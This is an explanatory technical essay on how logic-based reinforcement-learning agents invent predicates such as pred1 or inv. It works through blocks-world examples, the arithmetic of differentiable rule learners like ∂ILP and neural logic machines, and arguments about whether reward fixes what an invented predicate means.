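# Inspecting the predicates invented by logic-based reinforcement-learning policies

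## Rule-based policies, invented predicates and what it means to inspect one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most agents store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, which people can't simply read. A smaller line of research trains agents whose behaviour consists of logical rules, such as "move block X onto block Y if nothing lies on either of them". These rules refer to properties and relations, which logicians call predicates. The agent's designers supply some predicates, and in certain systems the training process adds others under placeholder names such as pred1 or inv2. These are called invented predicates, and they have no ready-made explanation because no person defined them. Inspecting one means finding out what it stands for, and researchers have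 quite different expectations about how often that will be something people have a word for.

### A world of four blocks

Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained rule-based agents in a toy world with four blocks, a, b, c and d, and a floor. A state is one arrangement of the blocks, such as a and d on the floor, b on a, and c on b. In each state the agent takes an action of the form move(X,Y), which means "put X on Y". X and Y can each be any of the five objects, so there are 25 actions. Many of them change nothing, because the agent can lift only the top block of a column and cannot move the floor.

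Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the stacking task, where the goal is a single column, each move subtracts 0.02 from the total reward and completing the column adds 1. Four scattered blocks need three moves, so a perfect run scores 0.94. A policy gives a probability to each action in any state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, without any labels showing which moves were right.

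A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects. Jiang and Luo supplied three for stacking. on(X,Y) is true when X lies directly on Y, top(X) when X is the uppermost block of a column, and isFloor(X) when X is the floor. They had to supply top separately, because their logic has no "not" and so cannot express "nothing lies on X" by means of on. The capital letters are variables, blanks that any object can fill. With the blanks filled in, the state above comes to seven facts:

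```
on(a,floor)   on(b,a)   on(c,b)   on(d,floor)
top(c)        top(d)    isFloor(floor)
```

The extension of a predicate in a given state is the set of objects, or tuples of objects, that it is true of. The extension of top here is {c, d}. If the agent moves d onto c, the extension shrinks to {d}, but the meaning of top stays the same. Two predicates can therefore have the same extension in one state, or in every state a learner ever encounters, and still differ in meaning. This is much of why invented predicates are hard to inspect.

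A clause is one rule, with a head on the left and a body of conditions on the right:

```
move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Because the clause mentions no particular block, it applies unchanged to a world of seven blocks. But it is a poor policy for stacking. In the example state it allows move(d,c), which completes the column, but it equally allows move(c,d), which takes the column apart, and move(c,c) and move(d,d), which do nothing. A better policy has to distinguish a loose block on the floor from the top of a growing column, and none of the three given predicates does that alone. One long clause could express the distinction, but the clauses that Jiang and Luo's agent learned have only two conditions each, so the agent has to build the distinction in stages, using invented predicates.

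### Predicates that nobody supplied

Predicate invention is older than its use in reinforcement learning. It comes from inductive logic programming, a field in which a learner receives labelled examples and some background facts and searches for a logic program that accounts for the examples. That is supervised learning: someone has marked the right answers. The standard illustration, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give in full, is a learner that must define "grandparent" and knows only who is whose mother and who is whose father. Without invention it needs four clauses, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. The clause for a mother's mother is

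```
grandparent(X,Y) ← mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)
```

and the other three put "father" in place of the first "mother", the second, or both.

A learner that can add a predicate of its own finds something shorter:

```
inv(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
inv(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
grandparent(X,Y) ← inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y)
```

The first two lines show that inv means "parent". The new version of the program has seven atoms instead of twelve and gives the same answers about who is a grandparent. A reader can recover the original version by unfolding, which means replacing each occurrence of inv with its definition. Each of the two occurrences has two possible replacements, which gives the original four clauses.

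In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call a predicate symbol invented if it occurs in the learned program but in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. They call invention necessary if the learner's space of possible programs contains no solution without it, and useful if it makes the best solution smaller. By that standard, inv is useful but not necessary, since the four-clause program does the same job without it. A learner may therefore invent a predicate only to shorten the program, and such a predicate need not match a familiar concept.

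The invented predicate inv is easy to interpret in the family example because "mother" and "father" had meanings before learning began, and English has a word, "parent", for "mother or father". As in harder cases, though, the learner saw examples of grandparents but none of inv. A reward-trained policy has even less to learn from, because nobody labels the correct actions either. The invented predicate receives only a weak signal from the total score, through the rules that use it.

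### Clauses and valuation functions

In a rule-based policy an invented predicate can get its meaning in two ways. A clause-defined predicate gets it from clauses over other predicates, as inv does. One of those in Jiang and Luo's stacking policy is

```
pred2(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
```

which is true of any block that stands directly on the floor. (Y occurs only in the body, so it reads as "there is some Y".) When one invented predicate uses another, unfolding proceeds layer by layer until only given predicates remain. Recursive definitions resist this treatment. Suppose a learner defined inv(X,Y) by on(X,Y), or else by on(X,Z) together with inv(Z,Y). Replacing inv by its definition would bring inv back every time, without end. Yet a patient reader can see that it means "above".

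The other way is a valuation function, often a neural network, which computes a number for how true a predicate is from coordinates or pixels. In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), such a function takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects on the screen and returns a number between 0 and 1 for a predicate such as left_of. An inspector can plot where the number is high or try the function on chosen states, but has no definition to look up. Designers of such systems often choose the predicate's name in advance and leave only its meaning to training, so the inspector has to check whether the name fits.

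Some methods fall between the two. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed, public formulas for the distance and direction between two objects, and its system learns where to divide the resulting values into ranges. One resulting predicate is true when the distance between the agent and an enemy is at least 0 and less than 1. The system can join several ranges with "or" to make a broader predicate.

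### What "can it be inspected?" asks

People who say an invented predicate can or cannot be inspected may be answering any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same predicate.

The most modest question is whether the predicate is readable, meaning that someone can write its definition using predicates that people already understand. pred2 is readable, but a neural valuation function with a few hundred weights is not, regardless of what it computes.

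A written definition is faithful if it matches what the trained policy computes, but it may not. To learn rules by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, a system has to work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and consider many weighted candidate clauses at once. Printing the policy as true-or-false logic means keeping the clauses with large weights and dropping the rest. If the dropped clauses had some influence on the actions, the printed program describes a slightly different agent, and a reader could understand every line of it and still be mistaken about the original.

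A predicate is nameable if a short ordinary phrase has the same extension, including in states that training never visited. A readable predicate may not be nameable. Suppose a system like EXPIL joined the distance ranges 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The result could be named "within three units", or simply "close". If it joined 0 to 1, 4 to 5 and 9 to 10 instead, the definition would be just as readable, but no phrase other than the definition itself would fit. Conversely, an opaque network whose output is high exactly when one object is to the left of another can be named "left of", though nobody can read its weights.

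Most people want a predicate's name to help them predict what the agent will do. Suppose a stacking agent only ever saw one column grow in training, while the remaining blocks lay loose. One of its predicates marks the block that the next one should go on, and an observer calls it "top of the tallest column". The definition might instead be "top of any column of two or more blocks", which always picked out the same block in training. If the agent starts with one column of three blocks and another of two, a person relying on the name will expect the next block to go on the taller column, but the agent is as likely to choose the shorter. Only a state like this, where the two descriptions don't pick out the same blocks, can show whether the name predicts behaviour.

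### Three verdicts

An inspection can have three outcomes. The first is that the predicate is a human relation, meaning one that people already distinguish, such as "parent", "above" or "directly on the floor". The second is that it is a reward-fitting construct, which helps earn reward in the training states but matches no relation that people use. The predicate with three scattered distance ranges would be one if jumping at those distances happened to earn reward in the games the agent played. A construct isn't necessarily a mistake, and it may work better in the training states than any named concept, but nobody can say in advance what it will do in other states.

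The remaining verdict is duller and easy to overlook. Learners of this type do not invent predicates freely. According to Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, most systems that support invention need a user to restrict it, for instance by fixing how many arguments a new predicate takes and of what type, or by prescribing the shape of its clauses. Jiang and Luo gave every task the same four slots, two for predicates with one argument and two for predicates with two, whether or not the task called for them. A slot of the wrong size gets filled anyway. If the learner needs "X is on the floor" and has only a two-argument slot to put it in, it may produce

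```
inv(X,Y) ← pred2(X), on(Y,Z)
```

Every block lies on something, so the second condition holds for any block and Y adds almost no constraint. Such a predicate or argument is a template artefact. It exists because the template left a slot to fill, not for any deeper reason. Sometimes only part of a predicate is an artefact. In this example, Y is an artefact, but X carries a relation that a person would recognise.

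### Two expectations

Those who expect to read such policies argue that a logic program consists of separate statements, whereas a neural network's knowledge is spread over numbers that mean little individually. In the view of Cropper and Dumančić, logic is also close enough to natural language for people to read logic programs easily. Jiang and Luo adapted the supervised rule learner in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) for reinforcement learning. Evans and Grefenstette describe a learned program as an explicit structure that a person can inspect, understand and verify. They concede in a footnote that large programs with a number of invented predicates become less readable, but maintain that even a complex machine-made program is easier to understand than a large array of floating-point numbers. On this view, working out what pred1 means may be tedious,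 but a patient reader can do it because its definition ends in predicates whose meanings the designers fixed.

The reason to expect the contrary is that reward depends on actions, and many different meanings for the symbols inside a policy can lead to the same actions. Shindo and colleagues write that predicates built as neural networks and trained for reward alone frequently end up with poor or uninterpretable meanings, and that nothing in the learning process keeps "left" and "right" from being swapped. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 review, describes a reinforcement-learning case in which the agent keeps all the concepts relevant to its task distinct but may still swap them, which can do harm when someone reuses the concepts in other tasks. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that learn a model of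 their environment. It says that predicting reward can be too weak a signal to align symbols with their intended meanings, and that one remedy is to train the symbols directly on the correct labels. If this is right, pred1 may be no more than a hidden unit of a neural network written in logical notation.

The two expectations largely concern different predicates. The optimists are mostly thinking of predicates defined by clauses, and the pessimists of predicates whose meanings a network computes. A predicate that a learner defines by clauses over on, top and isFloor cannot confuse "on" with "under", because the designers fixed the meaning of on before training. But reward doesn't determine which of many possible definitions the learner arrives at, so the learner could still invent a predicate that no person would have chosen.

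### What these systems can do in late 2026

Rule-based agents still operate in small worlds, where they stack blocks, cross grids and play simple games. The more ambitious ones play a few Atari games with the objects already detected for them. Shindo and colleagues used Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, with software that reads object positions from the game's memory. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, used two of those games and the Minecraft-like Crafter, again with objects supplied. They argue that rules for low-level actions grow too complex to read, so they use rules only to choose between broader skills, such as surfacing for oxygen, which neural networks carry out.

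First-order rules lose their advantage when a task has no objects to relate. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), rule lists transferred to larger versions of DoorKey, a grid game about fetching a key and opening a door, but did worse than decision trees at balancing a pole on a cart.

Few of these recent systems invent predicates for a policy in the full sense. Emunds and colleagues have language models write the rules, but the designers wrote the predicates for DoorKey. The agent in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) invents predicates as it goes, and it solves a lava-crossing task in the dungeon game MiniHack with a planning algorithm. But its predicates belong to a model of how the world changes, and people still engineer the basic vocabulary by hand. The published examples of invented predicates inside the policy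 itself come mainly from block worlds and small games.

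## How a differentiable logic policy invents a predicate

In Jiang and Luo's method, neural logic reinforcement learning, the four invented predicates exist before training starts. Each is a slot with a set number of arguments and a long list of possible definitions, and training only adjusts how much weight each definition gets. The method works by arithmetic on truth values, and following that arithmetic shows what can influence the meaning of a predicate such as pred2.

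### A truth value for every atom

An atom is a predicate with its arguments, and a ground atom is one whose arguments are particular objects, such as on(b,a). In a world of five objects, a one-argument predicate has 5 ground atoms and a two-argument predicate has 25. The stacking task has 120 ground atoms in total, from the given predicates on, top and isFloor, the action predicate move, and four invented predicates, two with one argument and two with two.

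The system represents a state as a valuation vector, a list with one number per ground atom. Each number is the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the atom is true. In the example state, where c lies on b, b lies on a, and d stands alone, the starting vector e₀ has a 1 for each of the seven known facts and a 0 for the other 113 atoms. The 60 entries for invented predicates and the 25 for move all start at 0, and deduction has to fill them in.

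### Four slots and their candidates

Jiang and Luo write a rule template as three values: the number of arguments in the head, the number of extra variables in the body, and whether the body may use invented predicates. The four slots that they used in every task have these templates, with one clause each:

```
(1,1,True)   (1,2,False)   (2,1,True)   (2,1,True)
```

The template (1,2,False), for example, is a slot for a property of one object. Its definition may refer to two further objects but can use only given predicates. Each (2,1,True) is a slot for a relation between two objects, and its definition may also use the other invented predicates.

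Before training, a program writes out every clause that fits each template. The procedure comes from ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming), the supervised rule learner by Evans and Grefenstette. A body has exactly two conditions, which may be the same condition twice. Clauses cannot mention particular objects. Every variable in the head must also occur in the body, the head cannot reappear in its own body, and swapping the two conditions does not count as a new clause. Under these restrictions the template (1,2,False) has 84 candidates in the stacking task, including these four:

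```
pred(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)
pred(X) ← top(X), top(X)
pred(X) ← on(X,Y), on(Y,Z)
pred(X) ← on(X,X), isFloor(Y)
```

A person would read these candidates as "X stands on the floor", "X is the top of a column", "X lies on another block" and, since nothing lies on itself, "never true". A (2,1,True) slot has several hundred candidates because its body can use more predicates.

The templates therefore fix the number of invented predicates and their arity (the number of arguments each takes) before the agent makes its first move. The learner cannot add a fifth predicate or a three-argument relation such as "between". It also cannot join two alternatives with "or", because each slot holds a single clause, so it cannot define "parent" or "above", which each need two clauses.

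Jiang and Luo argue that such templates require little knowledge of the task, and nothing in (2,1,True) refers to blocks. They reused the four slots in cliff-walking, where an agent crosses a small grid without stepping off an edge, and changed only the templates for the action predicates. They report that an exhaustive search easily finds good templates for these. The slots still limit which kinds of concept can emerge.

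### Weighing the candidates

Every candidate j for a slot n has a trainable parameter θ[n,j]. The softmax function turns the parameters of one slot into positive weights that add up to 1:

```
w[n,j] = exp(θ[n,j]) / Σₖ exp(θ[n,k])
```

Training the policy changes only these weights and the ones for the action clauses. Because a slot's weights always add up to 1, the slot cannot be left undefined, so unneeded slots produce template artefacts.

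The system computes a candidate's value by multiplying the truth values of its two conditions. If the body contains an extra variable, the system tries every object in that position and keeps the largest product. For example, the candidate "on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)" has the value 1 for block d, because setting Y to the floor gives 1 × 1 = 1. For b, the only object with on(b,Y) = 1 is a, and isFloor(a) is 0, so the value is 0. Evans and Grefenstette compared three ways of computing a fuzzy "and" and chose the product because it sends the training signal to both conditions. Taking the smaller of the two values, for instance, sends no signal to the larger one.

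The value of an invented predicate is the weighted average of the values of all its candidates. Suppose that midway through training the weights were 0.6 on "stands on the floor" and 0.4 on "is the top of a column". The predicate's value would then be 0.6 for a, 0 for b, 0.4 for c and 1 for d. At that stage the predicate is a blend with no definite extension, and it can imitate the "or" that the template rules out.

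### Deduction in steps

One deduction step applies all the candidates for all the slots at once. If h[n,j](e) stands for the result of applying candidate j of slot n to the valuation vector e, the step is

```
g(e) = e₀ + ⊕ₙ Σⱼ w[n,j] · h[n,j](e)
```

The inner sum is the weighted average. The system adds e₀ at each step so that the known facts stay true. The symbol ⊕ is the probabilistic sum:

```
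a ⊕ b = a + b − ab
```

This works as a soft "or". If one clause supports an atom with 0.6 and another with 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and it can never exceed 1. In the stacking task every predicate has one clause, so ⊕ has nothing to combine. ⊕ matters in the ON task, where the agent must put one particular block on another, because the predicate move has two clauses there. ∂ILP also uses the probabilistic sum, to merge new conclusions with old ones. Evans and Grefenstette first tried the maximum for this, but found that it interfered with the gradient.

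A single step cannot reach a conclusion that depends on another conclusion, so the system repeats it t times with the same weights:

```
f⁰(e₀) = e₀
fᵗ(e₀) = g(fᵗ⁻¹(e₀))
```

The stacking policy needs at least three steps. pred1 and pred2 depend only on given predicates, so they get their values in step one. pred3 and pred4 depend on pred1 and pred2, so they get their values in step two. Step three computes the value of move from pred3 and pred4.

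### From truth values to moves

After the last step, each of the 25 move atoms has a truth value v(a), and the agent needs a probability for each action. Let σ be the sum of the 25 values and |A| the number of actions. Jiang and Luo use this rule:

```
p(a) = v(a) / σ                if σ ≥ 1
p(a) = v(a) + (1 − σ) / |A|    if σ < 1
```

The poor policy from the first section, move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y), makes four move atoms fully true in the example state, so each of those moves has a probability of 1/4. If no move atom is true at all, the agent picks each action with a probability of 1/25.

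The rule matters when a policy is still uncertain. Suppose move(d,c) has the value 0.3 and all the other move atoms have 0. Plain normalisation, which divides every value by the total, would give the right move a probability of 0.3/0.3 = 1. The agent would already play perfectly with most of its weight still spread over other clauses, so it would gain nothing by concentrating that weight. Under the actual rule, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7/25 = 0.328, and it rises to 0.904 when the value is 0.9. The agent therefore gets more reward by raising the value towards 1, which it can do only by concentrating its weights. Jiang and Luo explain that with plain normalisation the agent only has to give the desired actions higher values than the others, which in practice leads to "tricky policies". They consider the rule crucial for learning policies that people can interpret.

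The pressure towards a single definition per slot extends to the invented predicates, since the weights multiply along the chain of definitions. The five rules of the stacking policy ended with weights between 0.90 and 0.97. Because pred1 is used twice, those rules alone give a correct move a value of about 0.72, so the agent could still get a little more reward by raising all five weights. This pressure does not favour a familiar definition over a strange one.

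### What reaches an invented predicate

Jiang and Luo trained the agent with the simplest form of policy gradient, which adjusts each parameter θ in proportion to

```
A(s,a) · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂θ
```

The advantage A(s,a) is how much better action a turned out than expected in state s. A separate neural network with one layer of 20 units estimates the expected outcome. This network influences the rules only through the size and sign of A.

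Suppose the agent moves d onto c and completes the column, so that A is positive. Suppose also that the clause for move with the largest weight, w, is the one the agent eventually learned, move(X,Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y). This clause contributes the following to the value of the chosen action:

```
w · pred3(c) · pred4(d,c)
```

Training can make the move more probable by raising w or the value of either invented predicate. The gradient with respect to pred3(c) is proportional to w · pred4(d,c), so pred3 receives almost no training signal if the move clause has almost no weight or if pred4 is false of d and c.

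The signal that does get through then has to change the candidates' parameters. pred3(c) is the weighted average of what its candidates give for c, and its derivative with respect to the parameter of candidate j is

```
∂ pred3(c) / ∂θ[j] = w[j] · ( h[j](c) − pred3(c) )
```

After a good move, a candidate gains weight if its value for c is above the current average and loses weight if it is below. After a bad move, the reverse happens. The same calculation applies to pred1 and pred2 one level down, but the result is also multiplied by another weight and the value of another partner condition, so the signal usually weakens with depth.

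Nothing else affects the definition of pred3. No one supplies examples of blocks it should be true of, and the objective contains no penalty for odd definitions or bonus for short ones. A candidate affects the calculation only through its truth values in the states the agent visits. If two candidates are true of exactly the same objects in those states, the reward gives no basis for favoring either, and any difference between their final weights comes from their initial weights.

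According to Jiang and Luo, an advantage of reinforcement learning is that an agent can learn new concepts without human supervision, instead of describing a concept that people already have. Without that supervision, any match with a human concept must come from the given predicates, the short clauses that the templates impose, or the task itself, rather than from the training signal.

### Weights on combinations of clauses

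Other differentiable learners attach weights to different things, so they store an invented predicate differently. Neural logic reinforcement learning stores it as one list of weights over single clauses. ∂ILP uses a table, because Evans and Grefenstette define every predicate by two clauses joined by "or" and give a weight to each possible pair. In one of their small examples, one template has 8 candidate clauses and the other has 58, so the table holds 8 × 58 = 464 weights, while separate lists would need only 66.

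They adopted the table reluctantly. Their first version used separate lists, but on harder tasks it got stuck at solutions that no small change could improve. When two clauses for the same predicate each produced a conclusion, it kept only the larger value and discarded the information from the other clause. Jiang and Luo returned to weights on single clauses but replaced the maximum with the probabilistic sum. Their models fit into less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and the change also allowed longer chains of invented predicates.

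The two-clause form can express concepts that the one-clause slots cannot. In a supervised family-tree task, ∂ILP defined an invented predicate as "brother of someone or father of someone", which amounts to "male" in that data. But the table for this form takes so much memory that ∂ILP is limited to small problems and to predicates with at most two arguments.

∂ILP also depends on templates, and Evans and Grefenstette call this dependence the "key weakness" of their own and similar systems. They tried having a computer work through sets of templates, starting with the smallest. This removed the need to design templates by hand but required a large cluster of machines.

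### Weights on predicates

Neural logic machines, a design from 2019, do without clauses. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, describe the design before modifying it. A one-argument predicate is a row of numbers, one per object, and a two-argument predicate is a square grid. The network has several layers, and each layer computes new predicates from those of the layer before. Three fixed operations make predicates of different sizes compatible:

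- Expansion adds an argument that has no effect, so that top(X) becomes a grid over X and Y.
- Reduction removes an argument. Taking the largest value in each row of on(X,Y) gives "X lies on something", and taking the smallest gives "X lies on everything".
- Permutation reorders the arguments, which turns on(X,Y) into on(Y,X).

In a neural logic machine, each invented predicate is the output of a perceptron, a neural unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A row of real-valued weights therefore defines the predicate, and the machine applies these weights in the same way to every object or tuple of objects. The predicate can be true or false of objects, so it is a predicate in the logical sense, but it has no printable clause. This comes closest to the pessimists' view that an invented predicate is a hidden unit with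 a logical name.

Differentiable logic machines keep the layers and the three operations but replace the perceptrons. Zimmer and colleagues compute half of the new predicates with a soft "and" and the other half with a soft "or". In the version with two inputs,

```
and:   P = Q · Q′
or:    P = Q + Q′ − Q · Q′
where  Q = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ   and   Q′ = Σᵢ w′ᵢ Pᵢ
```

The sums run over all the predicates from the previous layer, and softmax makes the weights in each sum add up to 1. An invented predicate is thus two of these sums, or selectors, joined by a fixed connective. If each selector puts all its weight on one predicate, the result is an ordinary logical formula. Some selectors apply to negated predicates, which replace a truth value x with 1 − x. The options also include a constant, "true" for an "and" and "false" for an "or", which lets a predicate pass unchanged to the next layer.

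In Zimmer and colleagues' example, one selector picks "not top(X)" and the other picks "X lies on something". The new predicate is true of blocks that have another block on top. Jiang and Luo's agent could not have formed "not top(X)" directly, because its logic has no negation. With negation and the three operations, a differentiable logic machine could also construct top from on.

Reward alone does little to make the selectors settle on a single predicate. The system converts the values of the action atoms into probabilities with a softmax whose low temperature, 0.01, exaggerates small differences. An action atom that leads the others by 0.3 already gets nearly all the probability, so the incentive that Jiang and Luo built into their action rule is missing. Zimmer and colleagues instead push the selectors towards a choice with random noise, a falling temperature in the selectors, and dropout,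 which switches off parts of the network at random during training. How well the printed formulas perform depends separately on the effect of keeping only the largest weight in each selector.

### A switch for every condition

dNL-ILP (differentiable neural logic ILP) builds clauses from multiplicative neurons. Payani and Fekri (2020), in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, give each possible condition xᵢ its own membership weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, which works like a dimmer switch. The body of a clause then has the value

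```
Πᵢ ( 1 − mᵢ (1 − xᵢ) )
```

If mᵢ is 0, the factor is 1 and the condition has no effect. If mᵢ is 1, the factor equals xᵢ, so a false condition makes the whole body false. A second layer joins several of these bodies with "or", with a switch for each body. An invented predicate consists of these two layers. Because the switches are independent, its clauses can have any number of conditions.

The switches may settle between 0 and 1, leaving no definite rule to print. Where readability matters, Payani and Fekri add a penalty proportional to mᵢ(1 − mᵢ), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Of the signals described so far, only this penalty directly favors a crisp definition, but like the others it does not depend on what the definition means.

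In their block-stacking experiment, people supplied most of the intermediate concepts. The designers defined sameH(X,Y), for instance, which is true of two boxes with the same horizontal position. The system learned the rule for move and a way to read positions from images. Zimmer and colleagues note that this work does not show good policies without such help. When they tested dNL-ILP on supervised tasks, it did worse than ∂ILP, which they attribute to the very general form of its rules.

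A more recent supervised learner, *ANDRE* (2026), extends the switches to three settings per condition: include it, include its negation, or leave it out. It needs no rule templates. Additional loss terms ensure that the variables in a clause connect properly and that the settings become definite enough to print.

### Counting the weights

Zimmer and colleagues compare how many weights each design needs for one module, which computes a group of new predicates. Here p is the number of input predicates, n_A is the number of conditions in each new predicate, and n_O is the number of new predicates. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors. The numbers below are for p = 20 and n_O = 8.

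| Design | Growth in weights | Two conditions | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP, neural logic reinforcement learning | C(p, n_A) · n_O | 1,520 | 38,760 |
| Differentiable logic machines | p · n_A · n_O | 320 | 640 |
| Neural logic machines, dNL-ILP | p · n_O | 160 | 160 |

C(p, n_A) is the number of ways to choose n_A predicates out of p. It appears in the top row because those systems list every possible body in advance and give each one a weight. For ∂ILP the figure is too low, because choosing one of 190 bodies for each of two clauses gives 36,100 possible pairs per predicate. A selector avoids the list by choosing each condition separately. Across a network with L layers, the count grows as L · n_A · n_O² for differentiable logic machines and as L · n_O² for neural logic machines.

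Zimmer and colleagues caution that the modules in the bottom row, which looks best, are not really comparable with the others. Perceptrons yield no formula, and the looser form of dNL-ILP makes it harder to train. The savings still matter in practice. In their experiments, neural logic reinforcement learning ran out of memory when sorting lists of 50 elements, while both kinds of logic machine could handle them.

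### Inventing predicates in bulk

Using fewer weights also makes it possible to supply far more slots than a task needs. In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022) rebuilt ∂ILP to run with up to 150 slots. They gave every predicate two arguments and two clauses of two conditions each, and put the weights on single conditions. With n predicates to choose from, a pair of such clauses has on the order of n⁴ possible bodies, whereas a single condition has about n options. For 150 predicates, weighting every pair of clauses would take roughly 76 billion weights, while weighting single conditions takes about 90,000, before counting the different ways to arrange the variables. An invented predicate in this system is four separate selectors, one for each condition.

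All their tasks were supervised. In one, the learner had to define "divisible by 6" using only zero and the successor relation, which links each number to the next. With three slots, the minimum for this task, none of 10,000 runs found a correct program. With five slots, 0.11% of runs did, and with fifty, 60 of 100 runs did. Extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement. By their estimate, a learner with five slots would need about 750 restarts to match a single fifty-slot run's chance of success.

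Gradient descent finds solutions more easily when it has many spare predicates, but each one also ends up with a definition, which makes the result harder to inspect. An inspector has to trace which predicates the target depends on and discard the rest before asking what the remaining ones mean.

Purgał and colleagues also found that the number of predicates a task requires is a poor guide to its difficulty. Their system learned "divisible by 5", which takes four predicates, in 61% of runs. It learned "Y is X plus 4", which takes only two, in 4% of runs. They attribute the difficulty to predicates that relate two arguments through a third object, as in

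```
inv(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,Y)
```

This clause means "X is two places above Y", which has the same structure as "grandparent". So some relations that people can easily name are among the hardest for this kind of learner to invent, even with labelled examples.

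## What theory says about whether reward fixes a predicate's meaning

Optimists rely on the given predicates having fixed meanings, while pessimists point out that nothing in the training signal refers to what an invented predicate means. Both can be right, because an invented predicate's meaning can be arbitrary and still be easy to look up after training.

### Unfolding and its limits

If no invented predicate in a policy refers to itself, directly or through others, a reader can rewrite every definition using only given predicates. The reader first lists the invented predicates so that each definition uses only given predicates and invented ones from earlier in the list. The first definition then contains only given predicates, so the reader substitutes it wherever that predicate occurs further down, and does the same with each later definition in turn. Extra variables need fresh names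 at each step so that unrelated variables with the same name don't merge. The procedure always finishes, because each pass eliminates one invented predicate, and it works however the learner arrived at the definitions. In this sense, every non-recursive predicate defined by clauses is readable in principle.

Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016), in *Theory reconstruction*, give a small example that involves neither rewards nor labels. Their database records who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. They rewrite the patterns in it using four invented predicates, two of which are

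```
h1(X)   ⇔ smokes(X) ∧ cancer(X)
h2(X,Y) ⇔ smokes(X) ∧ friends(X,Y)
```

Substituting the definitions back recovers the original patterns exactly. The invented predicates can also be named in ordinary words; h2, for example, is "Y's smoking friend". Such names are common when a definition joins two familiar conditions.

Longer definitions are less obliging. A reader can follow every condition in

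```
inv(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,W), isFloor(W), top(Y)
```

The predicate is true when X is second from the bottom of some column and Y is at the top of some column, possibly the same one. No shorter phrase describes it accurately, so it is readable but hard to name.

Unfolding can also produce very long definitions. In the following chain, each predicate uses the previous one twice:

```
inv1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,Y)
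inv2(X,Y) ← inv1(X,Z), inv1(Z,Y)
inv3(X,Y) ← inv2(X,Z), inv2(Z,Y)
```

Written in terms of "on", the three definitions have two, four and eight conditions, and the tenth would have 1,024. Growth is faster when predicates have alternative clauses. In ∂ILP's format, with two clauses of two conditions each, a predicate can unfold into 2 clauses at the first layer, 8 at the second, 128 at the third and 32,768 at the fourth. Length is not a serious obstacle for policies as small as Jiang and Luo's stacking policy, which has three layers and one clause per predicate, so its rule for move unfolds into at most eight conditions.

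Length is also a poor guide to whether a name exists. The tenth predicate in the chain means "X is 1,024 places above Y", which a reader can see from the layered version but would struggle to find in a flat list of 1,024 conditions. People use intermediate concepts for the same reason. In their survey, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues mention the rules of Connect Four, which define a win in terms of lines, and lines in terms of columns, rows and diagonals. A program can be written without these concepts, but it becomes much longer. Unfolding such a program removes both the word "line" and the concept.

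Recursive definitions have no finite unfolding in general. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues use the example of finding the last element of a list. With recursion, two clauses handle lists of any length, whereas without it the learner needs a separate clause for each length. "Above" behaves the same way. With four blocks, one block can be at most three places above another, so three clauses are enough:

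```
above(X,Y) ← on(X,Y)
above(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,Y)
above(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,W), on(W,Y)
```

In a column of five blocks, these clauses do not derive that the top block is above the bottom one. A recursive predicate therefore has a finite unfolding for any world of fixed size, but no single finite unfolding works for all sizes.

### Why equal actions earn equal reward

The argument against inspectability starts from the fact that an invented predicate affects the world only through the actions it helps to choose. Let φ stand for the predicate's extension in every state, and π_φ for the policy that results when the rules use it. A run τ is a sequence of states and actions with total reward R(τ). The expected reward of a policy π is

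```
J(π) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ)     (summed over all runs τ)
P(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …
```

The factors written p describe the world, namely where a run starts and what each action leads to. Neither these factors nor R(τ) depends on φ.

Now replace φ with another predicate ψ. Suppose the new policy gives every action the same probability as the old one in every state that the old one can reach. Both policies start in the same states and choose their first action with the same probabilities, so they reach the same next states equally often. Repeating this step by step shows that every run has the same probability under both policies. Therefore

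```
J(π_ψ) = J(π_φ)
```

More training or a better optimiser cannot change this result. If φ is "above" and ψ is an odd construct that leads to the same actions, the policy earns the same reward with either one.

The two predicates may differ in states that the agent never reaches, or in states that it often visits if other conditions in the rule make the difference irrelevant. In the rule move(X,Y) ← inv(X), top(X), top(Y), it doesn't matter whether inv is true of a block with something on top of it, because top(X) already excludes that block. Policies can also earn the same reward by taking different actions. Four scattered blocks can form 24 different columns, each in three moves, so policies that build different columns all earn 0.94.

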